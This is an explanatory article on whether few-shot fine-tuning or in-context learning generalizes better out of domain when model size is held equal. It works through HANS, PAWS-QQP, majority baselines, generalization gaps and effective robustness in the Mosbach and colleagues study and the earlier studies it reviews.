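# Comparing few-shot fine-tuning and in-context learning out of domain at equal model size

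## Two ways to adapt a language model, and how generalization is tested

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or following words. Practitioners use labelled examples to adapt it to a particular task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning uses the examples to update the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during pretraining. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and places the examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Both methods are "few-shot" when they use only a handful of labelled examples, here 2 to 128 and usually 16.

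Fine-tuning and in-context learning may differ in how well they handle inputs unlike the examples they were given. Researchers argued in 2022 that in-context learning handles such inputs better, but they mostly compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with the same models and the same number of examples, and found that they generalize about equally well.

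### One example through both methods

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*).

A language model takes running text as its input and has no slots for a premise, a hypothesis and a label. Two devices bridge the difference. A pattern is a text template into which the input goes, for instance "{premise} question: {hypothesis} Yes or No?", followed by the prefix "answer:". A verbalizer maps the task's labels to words that the model can output, here Yes for entailment and No for its absence. One labelled example written out in this way and placed in a prompt is a demonstration. A prompt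 with 16 demonstrations then looks like this, shortened and with an invented second example:

```
The judge was paid by the actor. question: The actor paid the judge. Yes or No? answer: Yes
The library shuts at noon on Fridays. question: The library is open on Friday evenings. Yes or No? answer: No
(demonstrations 3 to 16, in the same form)
The doctor was paid by the actor. question: The doctor paid the actor. Yes or No? answer:
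```

The last line is the test input, and it stops where the label word should come. The model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the next one, but Mosbach and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the two verbalizer words. If Yes gets 4%, No gets 3% and other words share the remaining 93%, the prediction is Yes, even though the correct answer here is No. Under this rule a model always gives a valid answer, even where it would have written something else when continuing the text freely. A general bias towards one of the two words can also make the model give the same answer for every input.

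For fine-tuning, the same 16 examples become 16 pairs of an input text and a target word. Mosbach and colleagues used a barer pattern here, which only adds a question mark:

| Input text | Target word |
|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge. ? | Yes |
| The library shuts at noon on Fridays. The library is open on Friday evenings. ? | No |
| (examples 3 to 16, in the same form) | Yes or No |

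Training passes over these pairs repeatedly and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each target word. At test time, the model receives the new sentence pair in the same pattern, without demonstrations, and the answer is again one of the two verbalizer words.

Some notation shows how close the two procedures are. Write T for the pattern, v for the verbalizer, θ for the pretrained weights and (x₁, y₁) to (x₁₆, y₁₆) for the labelled examples. In-context learning picks the label y with the highest value of

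p(v(y) | T(x₁) v(y₁) … T(x₁₆) v(y₁₆) T(x); θ).

Fine-tuning first looks for new weights θ′ that make the sum of −log p(v(yᵢ) | T(xᵢ); θ′) over the 16 examples small, and then picks the label with the highest value of

p(v(y) | T(x); θ′).

In one case the examples enter through the text on which the model conditions, in the other through the weights.

This kind of fine-tuning, called pattern-based, keeps the model's own word-prediction layer. The older kind, vanilla fine-tuning, replaces that layer with a randomly initialized classification layer, which has one output per label and needs no verbalizer. The difference matters with 16 examples because the new layer has no information about the task before training, whereas a model with its word-prediction layer can already guess between Yes and No before seeing any labels. Mosbach and colleagues cite earlier findings that pattern-based fine-tuning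 is efficient with few examples and has no advantage over vanilla fine-tuning with many. They chose pattern-based fine-tuning for their main comparison because it is the kind most similar to in-context learning.

Neither the pattern nor the verbalizer is a neutral wrapper. For the entailment datasets, the study prompted its models with three patterns:

| Pattern | Text | Answer prefix | Label words |
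|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | {premise} {hypothesis} ? | none | Yes, No |
| gpt-3 | {premise} question: {hypothesis} Yes or No? | answer: | Yes, No |
| eval-harness | {premise} Question: {hypothesis} True or False? | Answer: | True, False |

Without demonstrations, a person could hardly guess the task from the minimal pattern. The verbalizer can also be misleading. For duplicate questions, the paper's description maps Yes to "not duplicate" and No to "duplicate", although one of its patterns ends with "Do both questions ask the same thing?". Unless this is an error in the write-up, the label words contradicted the plain meaning of the prompt.

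The methods also differ in their practical demands. In-context learning requires the whole prompt to fit in the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once. For OPT, the family of openly released models that Mosbach and colleagues used, the window is 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 32 randomly chosen examples from one of their entailment datasets exceed it. The model must also process every demonstration again for each test input. Fine-tuning can use a training set of any size and keeps test inputs short, but it requires a training run and usually produces a separate copy of the model for each task.

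### Encoder and decoder models

Pretrained language models come in two main designs, and the design limits which adaptation methods a researcher can use. Encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Decoder models such as GPT-3 and OPT learn to predict the next word from the words before it, which is the skill needed to complete a prompt that ends with "answer:".

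Fine-tuning works on both encoders and decoders. Encoders can also use pattern-based fine-tuning, with a blank in the pattern where the label word belongs. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, placed the blank between premise and hypothesis and had RoBERTa fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". But Mosbach and colleagues wrote that they knew of no encoders with a strong ability to learn from demonstrations, as in-context learning requires. Models that combine an encoder with a decoder, such as T5, responded well to instructions only after an extra round of supervised training on instruction data, which would have made it hard to tell whether good generalization came from the adaptation method or the additional training. Only decoders were therefore suitable for comparing the two methods.

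This was a practical limit in 2023, and later work has loosened it. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) made DeBERTa, an encoder that Microsoft released in 2020, continue prompts without further training. The method appends blanks to the end of the prompt and repeatedly fills in the first one; for classification, a related procedure ranks the candidate answers by approximate likelihood. On RTE, an entailment dataset described below, DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.2% with a few demonstrations, compared with 50.9% for a GPT-3 with 1.3 billion. However, DeBERTa scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, so they did not help it on this task. Its pretraining also used more than three times as much computation as that GPT-3's, so the two models differ in more than design. Samuel did not fine-tune the same DeBERTa on the same few examples, which a matched comparison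 for encoders would require.

### Data unlike the examples

In-domain test data come from the same dataset as the training examples or demonstrations. Out-of-domain data come from a different dataset for the same task. The phrase "for the same task" has a formal reading. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y as

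p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and p(y | x) how probable each label is for a given input. In covariate shift, p(x) differs between training and test data while p(y | x) stays the same. New kinds of sentence appear, but any given pair keeps its correct label, so a model that had learned the task itself would have no reason to do worse. When p(y | x) changes, the shift is a label shift: "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and can be praise in a review of mascara. There it is unclear what good generalization would even mean. Hupkes and colleagues caution that a covariate shift often brings some label shift along unintentionally.

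The matched study drew its labelled examples from three English datasets. MNLI is a large entailment dataset with 392,702 training pairs from several genres of text, written and labelled by crowdworkers as entailment, contradiction or neutral. RTE is a much smaller entailment dataset with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Mosbach and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from MNLI so that it would also have two labels. QQP contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to identify which pairs are duplicates.

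The out-of-domain data are challenge sets, which are test sets built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS is paired with MNLI and RTE, and PAWS-QQP with QQP. Hupkes and colleagues name both HANS and PAWS, the collection that includes PAWS-QQP, as cases of covariate shift. These cases are deliberately extreme, because their creators selected or generated the inputs to make a particular shortcut fail. A score on either set therefore measures how well a model resists that shortcut, which is a narrower ability than handling unfamiliar text in general, such as a new genre or topic.

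### The lexical-overlap shortcut

HANS targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the judge and the actor above, but the wrong answer for the test input in the sample prompt. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

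Training on MNLI favors learning this rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for about 89% of the pairs to which it applies. The exceptions are weak evidence against it, since 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

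McCoy and colleagues generated sentence pairs from templates to test whether models had learned the rule. For lexical overlap, they wrote five templates in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and five in which it does not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. HANS has two other parts of the same size that cover special cases of the same shortcut, but the matched study used only the lexical-overlap part. The vocabulary is small and plain, and nearly any of the nouns can sensibly do any of the actions, so a model cannot rely on how plausible a hypothesis sounds.

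They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The best was the smaller, base version of BERT, with vanilla fine-tuning on the whole training set. It reached 84% on MNLI's own test data. On the lexical-overlap pairs of HANS, it was right 95% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis and 16% of the time when it did not. BERT got none of the non-entailed pairs right when the premise was a passive sentence, as in the doctor example, or when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and". The other three models got 1% or 2% of non-entailed pairs right overall.

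The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this result. On a sample from all of HANS, crowdworkers scored 76% and linguists 97%, and the crowdworkers' errors were split almost equally between entailed and non-entailed pairs. BERT was also able to learn the distinction. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, it scored close to 100% throughout. That score is limited evidence of generalization, because the added pairs came from the same templates as the test. When the researchers withheld some sentence types from training, BERT transferred to some of them and failed completely on others. Still, the improvement suggests that the shortcut came mainly from the training data rather than the network.

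The finding made HANS a standard test and contributed much to fine-tuning's reputation for learning shortcuts. The setup is now dated. It used one small encoder with a new classification layer, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, and the shortcut gave the correct label in most of the examples where it applied. The finding doesn't establish how a decoder a hundred times larger would behave after fine-tuning on sixteen examples.

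PAWS-QQP applies the same idea to duplicate questions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that about 80% of the QQP question pairs with identical words in a different order are paraphrases, so a model can again score well by ignoring word order. They swapped words of the same type within Quora questions, used a language model to keep the results that read naturally, and had people correct the sentences. They then had five raters judge each pair and dropped pairs on which fewer than four agreed. One resulting pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on PAWS-QQP.

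### Majority baselines

BERT's 33% accuracy on PAWS-QQP is well below the 50% expected from random guessing because BERT did little more than answer "duplicate" for every pair. Only 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always gives that answer scores about 31%.

The accuracy obtained by always giving the most common label is the majority baseline. Mosbach and colleagues report these values for their datasets:

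| Dataset | Task | Role | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, without neutral pairs | entailment | in-domain | 51.2% |
| RTE | entailment | in-domain | 52.7% |
| QQP | duplicate questions | in-domain | 63.2% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | entailment | out-of-domain | 50.0% |
| PAWS-QQP | duplicate questions | out-of-domain | 71.8% |

An accuracy of 70% is therefore well above the baseline on HANS but below it on PAWS-QQP. The baseline for MNLI also depends on how its three labels are reduced to two. Merging the neutral pairs with the contradictions, instead of removing them, raises it to 64.5%.

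Scoring above the baseline is not sufficient evidence of generalization either. On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, BERT gets 95% of the entailed pairs right but only 16% of the non-entailed ones. Because the two groups are equal in size, its average is about 55%, slightly above the 50% baseline, even though it relies almost completely on the shortcut. Separate accuracies for entailed and non-entailed pairs are therefore far more informative than the average on HANS.

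Baselines matter most when a study compares scores across datasets. Robustness is commonly summarized by the generalization gap, which is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score, and a small or negative gap is considered good. A program that answers "not duplicate" to every pair of questions scores 63.2% on QQP (in-domain) and 71.8% on PAWS-QQP (out-of-domain). Its gap of −8.6 points looks better than the 5-point gap of a model that scores 85% on QQP and 80% on PAWS-QQP.

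## What the earlier comparisons held unequal

For the view that in-context learning generalizes better out of domain, Mosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave GPT-3 a handful of demonstrations and set its scores beside those of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models that they had adapted in different ways. Both groups reported that prompted models held up better on unfamiliar data. However, the prompted and fine-tuned models differed in much more than the method of adaptation:

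| Study | Models | Parameters | Labelled examples | Training | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002), prompted | undisclosed | 16, or 8 for reading comprehension | none | accuracy, gap |
| Si and colleagues | BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 340M and 354M | all of MNLI (393,000) or QQP (364,000) | 20 epochs, new classification layer | accuracy, gap |
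| Awadalla and colleagues | decoders, prompted | up to 175B | 0, 1 or 4 | none | effective robustness |
| Awadalla and colleagues | encoders, decoders and combined designs, fully fine-tuned | from 11M | the whole SQuAD training set | usually 2 epochs, new answer-selection layer | effective robustness |
| Awadalla and colleagues | the same designs, few-shot fine-tuned | up to about 1.5B | 16 to 1,024 | usually 10 epochs or more, with or without a new layer | effective robustness |

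An epoch is one pass through the training data. The training details for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large come from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). Its eight scores for the two models exactly match those of Si and colleagues, who almost certainly took them from this earlier paper.

### HANS: a smaller gap at lower accuracy

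Si and colleagues drew 16 demonstrations at random from the training data of MNLI or QQP and tested GPT-3 on the matching challenge set. The table gives the percentages of correct answers and the generalization gaps:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Gap | QQP | PAWS-QQP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
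| GPT-3, 16 demonstrations | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |

Si and colleagues write that GPT-3 is more accurate on the out-of-domain tests even when it is slightly worse in domain. On HANS, GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT, but RoBERTa scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-3. That difference is too small to show which model is better, because RoBERTa's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across Tu and colleagues' five runs, and GPT-3 has only a single score.

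GPT-3's gap between MNLI and HANS is 9.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's because GPT-3 scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI but only 1.8 points lower on HANS.

The gap is also hard to interpret here because MNLI has three labels in its original form and HANS has two. A program that picks one of the three labels at random gets 33% of MNLI right and 50% of HANS, where neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment. Its gap is therefore −17 points, far better than GPT-3's.

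GPT-3's scores also differ widely between the three parts of HANS, which its average does not show. Besides the lexical overlap part, HANS has a subsequence part, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and a constituent part, where the hypothesis is a complete phrase or clause of the premise. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" is a subsequence of "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", and "The judge slept" is a constituent of "If the judge slept, the actor left".

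| Part of HANS | GPT-3, entailed pairs | GPT-3, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 |

On lexical overlap, GPT-3 did better where the shortcut fails than where it works, so there is no sign that it relied on the shortcut. On the constituent part, it got fewer than half of the non-entailed pairs right. Si and colleagues note these remaining weaknesses and think they most likely come from pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues used only the lexical-overlap part of HANS, where GPT-3 averaged 92.4%, so their scores are not comparable with its overall 75.3%.

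### PAWS-QQP and the majority baseline

On PAWS-QQP, GPT-3 had an accuracy of 73.7% and RoBERTa 39.5%. But always answering "not duplicate" also scores around 70%, and GPT-3's margin over that baseline depends on which pairs were in the test.

Zhang and colleagues divided PAWS-QQP into 11,988 training pairs and 677 development pairs, with no separate test set. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the whole collection, so its majority baseline is 68.7%. The baseline of 71.8% that Mosbach and colleagues report must refer to a subset, most likely the development pairs, since 486 of 677 is 71.8%. Tu and colleagues tested their models on 677 pairs. If Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the same pairs, it beat the baseline by 1.9 points, or about 13 pairs. The standard error for a test of this size is about 1.7 points, so chance could easily produce that margin. If Si and colleagues used the whole collection,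 the margin is 5 points.

GPT-3 could have reached a total this close to the baseline without answering "not duplicate" throughout. Getting 74% of the duplicates and 74% of the other pairs right would give the same total and would show that the model had learned something about the task. Separate accuracies for the two labels would show which of these happened. An appendix reports that GPT-3 did better on PAWS-QQP with four demonstrations than with 16. It scored 80.5%, well above either baseline, although its score on QQP fell from 83.5% to 78.2%. The evidence that this model can resist the word-order shortcut is therefore stronger than the main result suggests, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt.

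### Three GPT-3 models, one method

OpenAI offered several models under the name GPT-3. Si and colleagues chose code-davinci-002 because it had been the most accurate in preliminary tests. They give parameter counts for two other models, 175 billion for text-davinci-001 and 6.7 billion for text-curie-001, but none for code-davinci-002. Mosbach and colleagues write that GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. This assumes that GPT-3 has the original model's 175 billion parameters and RoBERTa-large has about 350 million. The estimate is plausible, but it isn't based on a published parameter count for code-davinci-002, which produced the scores.

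The appendix also has PAWS-QQP results for the two models of known size:

| Model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS-QQP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 (175B) | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 (6.7B) | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting itself protects a model against shortcuts. With 175 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations, text-davinci-001 scored 42.4%, only 2.9 points above fine-tuned RoBERTa and 31.3 points below code-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models were tested with the same method and number of demonstrations, so the gap between their scores must come from the models.

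The scores for text-curie-001 also show why the gap is a weak measure. With 16 demonstrations, it has the smallest gap of the three models and by far the lowest accuracy. It scored only three to four points higher than a program that answers "duplicate" to every pair, which would get about 37% on QQP and 28% on the PAWS-QQP development pairs.

The choice of fine-tuned model matters too. Tu and colleagues trained four pretrained encoders on the same MNLI data and obtained these scores on HANS:

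| Fine-tuned model | Pretraining text | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110M) | 16 GB | 62.5 |
| BERT-large (340M) | 16 GB | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 160 GB | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | about 160 GB | 77.1 |

Prompted GPT-3's 75.3% is 13 points above BERT-base's 62.5% but slightly below RoBERTa-large's score. Training length also matters. BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in the original experiments of McCoy and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues raised this to 62.5% mainly by training for longer, while its MNLI score barely changed (84.0% and 84.5%).

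The choice of fine-tuned model also affects the comparison on AdvGLUE, a collection of standard test sets with small changes designed to mislead models. In their main table, Si and colleagues report an average of 69.3% for GPT-3 and 51.7% for fine-tuned RoBERTa. Their appendix adds DeBERTa, another fine-tuned encoder, at 62.1%, which reduces the advantage of prompting from 17.6 to 7.2 points. On the MNLI portion, DeBERTa and GPT-3 score within a point of each other.

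### Sixteen examples and a full dataset

GPT-3 received 16 examples, while the fine-tuned models trained on hundreds of thousands. The extra data helped the fine-tuned models in domain. On a challenge set it can also hurt, because a model can learn shortcuts from it that work on the training data and fail on the challenge set.

McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Tu and colleagues put the second number at 727, counting non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A prompt of 16 pairs drawn at random from the 393,000 contains on average about 0.09 pairs that support the rule and 0.03 that contradict it. Nearly every such prompt therefore contains no evidence for or against the rule, whereas a model fine-tuned on the full dataset has been trained on a few thousand relevant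 pairs, most of which favor it.

When Tu and colleagues removed enough of the exceptions from the training data, most pretrained models fell to near-chance accuracy on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. The fine-tuned models' HANS scores therefore reflect both the examples that happened to be in MNLI and the effect of fine-tuning itself, and comparing these models with a 16-example prompt cannot separate the two.

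Reading comprehension shows the same imbalance. Si and colleagues used MRQA, which has six source datasets for training and six target datasets for testing. They scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. GPT-3 averaged 77.2 on the target datasets with eight demonstrations from the source datasets, and the same with demonstrations from each target dataset itself. They suggest that the demonstrations may serve more to specify the task than to show the model what kind of input to expect. If so, the source data hardly affected GPT-3, and "out of domain" describes a much milder change for GPT-3 than for a model whose weights had adapted to all six source datasets.

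GPT-3 still did very well on MRQA, and this result does not depend on the gap. A fine-tuned RoBERTa with 123 million parameters scored 62.1 on the target datasets, 15 points below GPT-3. The strongest system from the MRQA competition scored 69.7.

The appendix includes one pair of scores for the same pretrained model adapted in two ways. T5 scored 69.7 after fine-tuning on SQuAD, one of the source datasets, and 71.7 after prompt tuning, which learns a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Prompt tuning is not in-context learning, since it still trains on a full dataset. But Si and colleagues expected prompting to be more robust because it keeps the pretrained weights intact, and here a method that does so scored two points higher.

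### More than 350 question-answering models

Awadalla and colleagues used a much broader sample, with models ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The in-domain dataset for all of them was SQuAD, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of words from the passage. Several of the 15 out-of-domain datasets also draw on Wikipedia, while others use Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, newspaper and medical articles, film plots or school science books. The researchers deliberately left out artificially altered questions, so their results are better evidence about unfamiliar text in general than results on HANS or PAWS-QQP.

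The researchers fine-tuned models in two ways. Span prediction adds a new layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage, so it corresponds to vanilla fine-tuning. Prompt fine-tuning keeps the model's existing output layer and trains it to write the answer, much like pattern-based fine-tuning. For in-context learning, they put one or four random SQuAD examples in the prompt. They repeated these runs three times with different examples, except for OPT-175B, which they ran only once with one example and once with four.

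Some differences favored prompting, but one probably lowered the prompted models' scores. The researchers cut the passages in the demonstrations to 100 tokens and the passage for the test question to 200, which can remove the sentence that contains the answer.

For most models, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other datasets well. Fully fine-tuned encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders all followed the same trend. Prompted models, with or without demonstrations, scored higher out of domain than expected from their SQuAD scores. Few-shot models with prompt fine-tuning also scored above the trend, but by less. Few-shot models with a new span-prediction layer stayed close to it.

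The best fine-tuned model and the best prompted model did about equally well out of domain, but the fine-tuned one was more than 10 points better in domain, on SQuAD. Prompting had an advantage only when each model's out-of-domain score was compared with its own in-domain score, as with GPT-3 and RoBERTa on HANS.

### Effective robustness

The distance from the trend is called effective robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it because models that do better in domain usually do better out of domain as well. A high out-of-domain score may therefore show only that a model is good at the task. Write s_in(f) and s_out(f) for the in-domain and out-of-domain scores of a model f. Its effective robustness is

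ρ(f) = s_out(f) − β(s_in(f)),

where β(x) is the out-of-domain score that one would expect from a reference model with in-domain score x. Awadalla and colleagues used fully fine-tuned models as the reference.

To find β, researchers plot the reference models with one score on each axis and fit a straight line. They first put both scores on the logit scale,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

because gains become harder near the top. Going from 90% to 95% means avoiding half of the remaining errors, whereas going from 50% to 55% means avoiding a tenth of them. The line then has the form

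logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fit gives a = 1 and b = −ln 4. The expected odds of a correct answer out of domain are then a quarter of the odds in domain. A reference model with 90% accuracy in domain has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 2.25 to 1 out of domain, or 69% accuracy. At 70% in domain, the odds fall from 2.33 to 1 to 0.58 to 1, or 37%.

A prompted model with 70% accuracy in domain and 55% out of domain would have an effective robustness of 55 − 37 = 18 points. A fine-tuned model with 90% and 68% would have an effective robustness of 68 − 69 = −1 point. The prompted model would be much more robust by this measure, even though its out-of-domain accuracy would be 13 points lower.

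Effective robustness also depends on the trend line being valid at the model's in-domain score. Prompted models tend to have lower in-domain scores than the fully fine-tuned models that define the line, so the comparison can involve extrapolation. Awadalla and colleagues found that the trend bends on DROP, one of the 15 datasets, where out-of-domain scores rose quickly only once a model had passed about 70 points on SQuAD. A straight line fitted to the models above the bend would predict scores that are too low for models below it, so any method that produced models below the bend would look robust.

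The number of labelled examples also complicates the comparison. In image classification, changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution seems to have no effect on effective robustness (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, 2022). If the same were true of all language models, comparing a four-example prompt with a full dataset would do little harm. It does seem to be true of models with a new span-prediction layer, since their few-shot and fully trained versions follow similar trends. But it is not true of GPT models with prompt fine-tuning, whose effective robustness fell as Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples.

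The effect of model size remains largely untested. The researchers examined it in fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, comparing only models with the same architecture and pretraining data, and found no strong correlation between size and effective robustness. But the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, and OPT-175B has more than 100 times as many. Other results from the same study suggest that size could matter. Among the few-shot models with prompt fine-tuning, the two with more than a billion parameters were the most robust, though the researchers could not tell whether size or architecture was the reason. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, OPT-175B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J were the only prompted models with any extra robustness.

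### Three measures, three rankings

Accuracy, gap and effective robustness can rank the same two models differently. GPT-3 and RoBERTa on HANS are a good example, and a program that answers yes or no by tossing a coin shows what each measure ignores:

| Measure | What it describes | Coin-tosser on a balanced yes/no task | GPT-3 and RoBERTa on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain accuracy | the share of correct answers on new data | 50% | RoBERTa ahead by 1.8 points |
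| Generalization gap | the loss from old data to new | 0 points | GPT-3 ahead by 9.7 points |
| Effective robustness | the lead over reference models with equal in-domain scores | above zero if such models score under 50% | GPT-3 probably far ahead |

The last entry is only a rough estimate, because Si and colleagues did not fit a trend. However, Tu and colleagues list ESIM, an older supervised network without pretraining, whose MNLI score is close to GPT-3's. ESIM scored 78.1% on MNLI and 49.1% on HANS, while GPT-3 scored 77.6% and 75.3%. GPT-3's weaker MNLI score cannot reasonably explain its 26-point lead on HANS. But the two models also differ in pretraining, so this comparison cannot show whether prompting is responsible for the lead.

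On PAWS-QQP, the coin-tosser does better than fine-tuned RoBERTa on all three measures. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with 39.5% for RoBERTa, and its gap between QQP and PAWS-QQP is zero, compared with 49.5 points. Fine-tuned models that score about 90% on QQP score only about 40% on PAWS-QQP. If accuracy on the two datasets rises together, the expected PAWS-QQP score for a model with 50% on QQP is even lower, so the coin-tosser's effective robustness is at least 10 points. A comparison with the majority baseline is therefore needed whichever measure of robustness is used.

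Out-of-domain accuracy is the most useful measure for someone who wants to deploy a model on unfamiliar text, because a small gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores doesn't help users if both scores are poor. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model does better out of domain than its general ability at the task would suggest. The gap is easy to compute, but poor in-domain performance can make it smaller, and a difference in gaps means little without the scores themselves.

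### From particular models to methods

Several conclusions about these particular models still hold. Given a few demonstrations, code-davinci-002 was much more accurate on PAWS-QQP than BERT-large and RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of QQP. It also outscored every fine-tuned system in the MRQA comparison on the target datasets. On HANS, it was about as accurate as RoBERTa-large. The comparison was useful to a practitioner in 2022 choosing between renting GPT-3 and training a RoBERTa model, and matching the sizes would have made it less useful.

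These results are much weaker evidence about the methods than about the models. Si and colleagues expected prompting to lose less out of domain because it preserves the pretrained weights, and they presented their experiments as a test of this idea. GPT-3's good scores fit the idea, but they would fit equally well if a larger model with more varied pretraining data resisted shortcuts better under any method. Si and colleagues limit their claim to GPT-3 compared with fine-tuned "smaller-scale" models. Among the limitations, they write that the small gap could be due to prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Mosbach and colleagues also accept the conclusion only for the specific models, not for the methods in general.

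The evidence from Awadalla and colleagues bears more directly on the choice of method. Decoders followed the ordinary trend after full fine-tuning with a new output layer, but prompted decoders lay above it, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference. However, the prompted models had seen at most four examples, while the fully fine-tuned ones had seen a whole training set. Models fine-tuned on a few examples with their existing output layer also rose above the trend. This suggests that part of the apparent benefit of prompting comes from using few examples and keeping that layer, both of which are possible with fine-tuning.

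Taori and colleagues proposed a companion measure that fits the question about methods better. Relative robustness is the change in out-of-domain accuracy when a researcher applies an intervention to a given model:

τ(f′) = s_out(f′) − s_out(f),

where f′ is the model with the intervention and f the same model without it. For the two adaptation methods, f could be a pretrained model after fine-tuning on 16 examples and f′ the same pretrained model with those 16 examples in its prompt. Neither of the 2022 studies reports this difference. Mosbach and colleagues measured it, and found that the general advantage of in-context learning disappeared.

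## Setting up a comparison at equal size

Measuring that difference fairly takes more than two models of the same size. Both methods also need the same examples, the same test data and the same way of turning probabilities into answers. On their conference poster, Mosbach and colleagues state a single rule, that researchers should compare approaches using models of the same size. Their paper goes further and controls several other factors, though not all of them:

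| Factor | In-context learning | Fine-tuning | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | OPT, seven sizes | OPT, the same seven sizes | yes |
| Labelled examples in the main comparison | 16, half per label | 16, half per label | yes |
| Data seeds | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Test data | one in-domain set, one challenge set | the same two sets | yes |
| Scoring | the likelier of two label words | the likelier of two label words | yes |
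| Pattern in the significance tests | gpt-3 | minimal | no |
| Candidates per set of examples | one per pattern | one per checkpoint | no |
| Main computing cost | at every query | during training | no |

A data seed is the random number that determines which examples a run receives. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights from some point in training.

### The models

Mosbach and colleagues used OPT models with 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 30 billion parameters. At each size, both methods start from the same weights, so architecture, pretraining and parameter count cannot explain a difference between the methods.

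All seven OPT models also learned from the same pretraining data, so differences in that data can't explain a difference in performance between two of them. By contrast, RoBERTa-base may have beaten the larger BERT-large on HANS because it was trained on more text.

The design requires full access to the weights. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3 through its API, but Mosbach and colleagues could not tell what kind of fine-tuning it used, so they excluded GPT-3. They also excluded encoders and instruction-tuned T5 models, for the reasons given earlier.

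Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe a family that reaches 175 billion parameters. Mosbach and colleagues stopped at 30 billion because no larger model fitted on their hardware, eight graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. A rough calculation shows why. Training with their optimizer, AdamW, requires storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per parameter:

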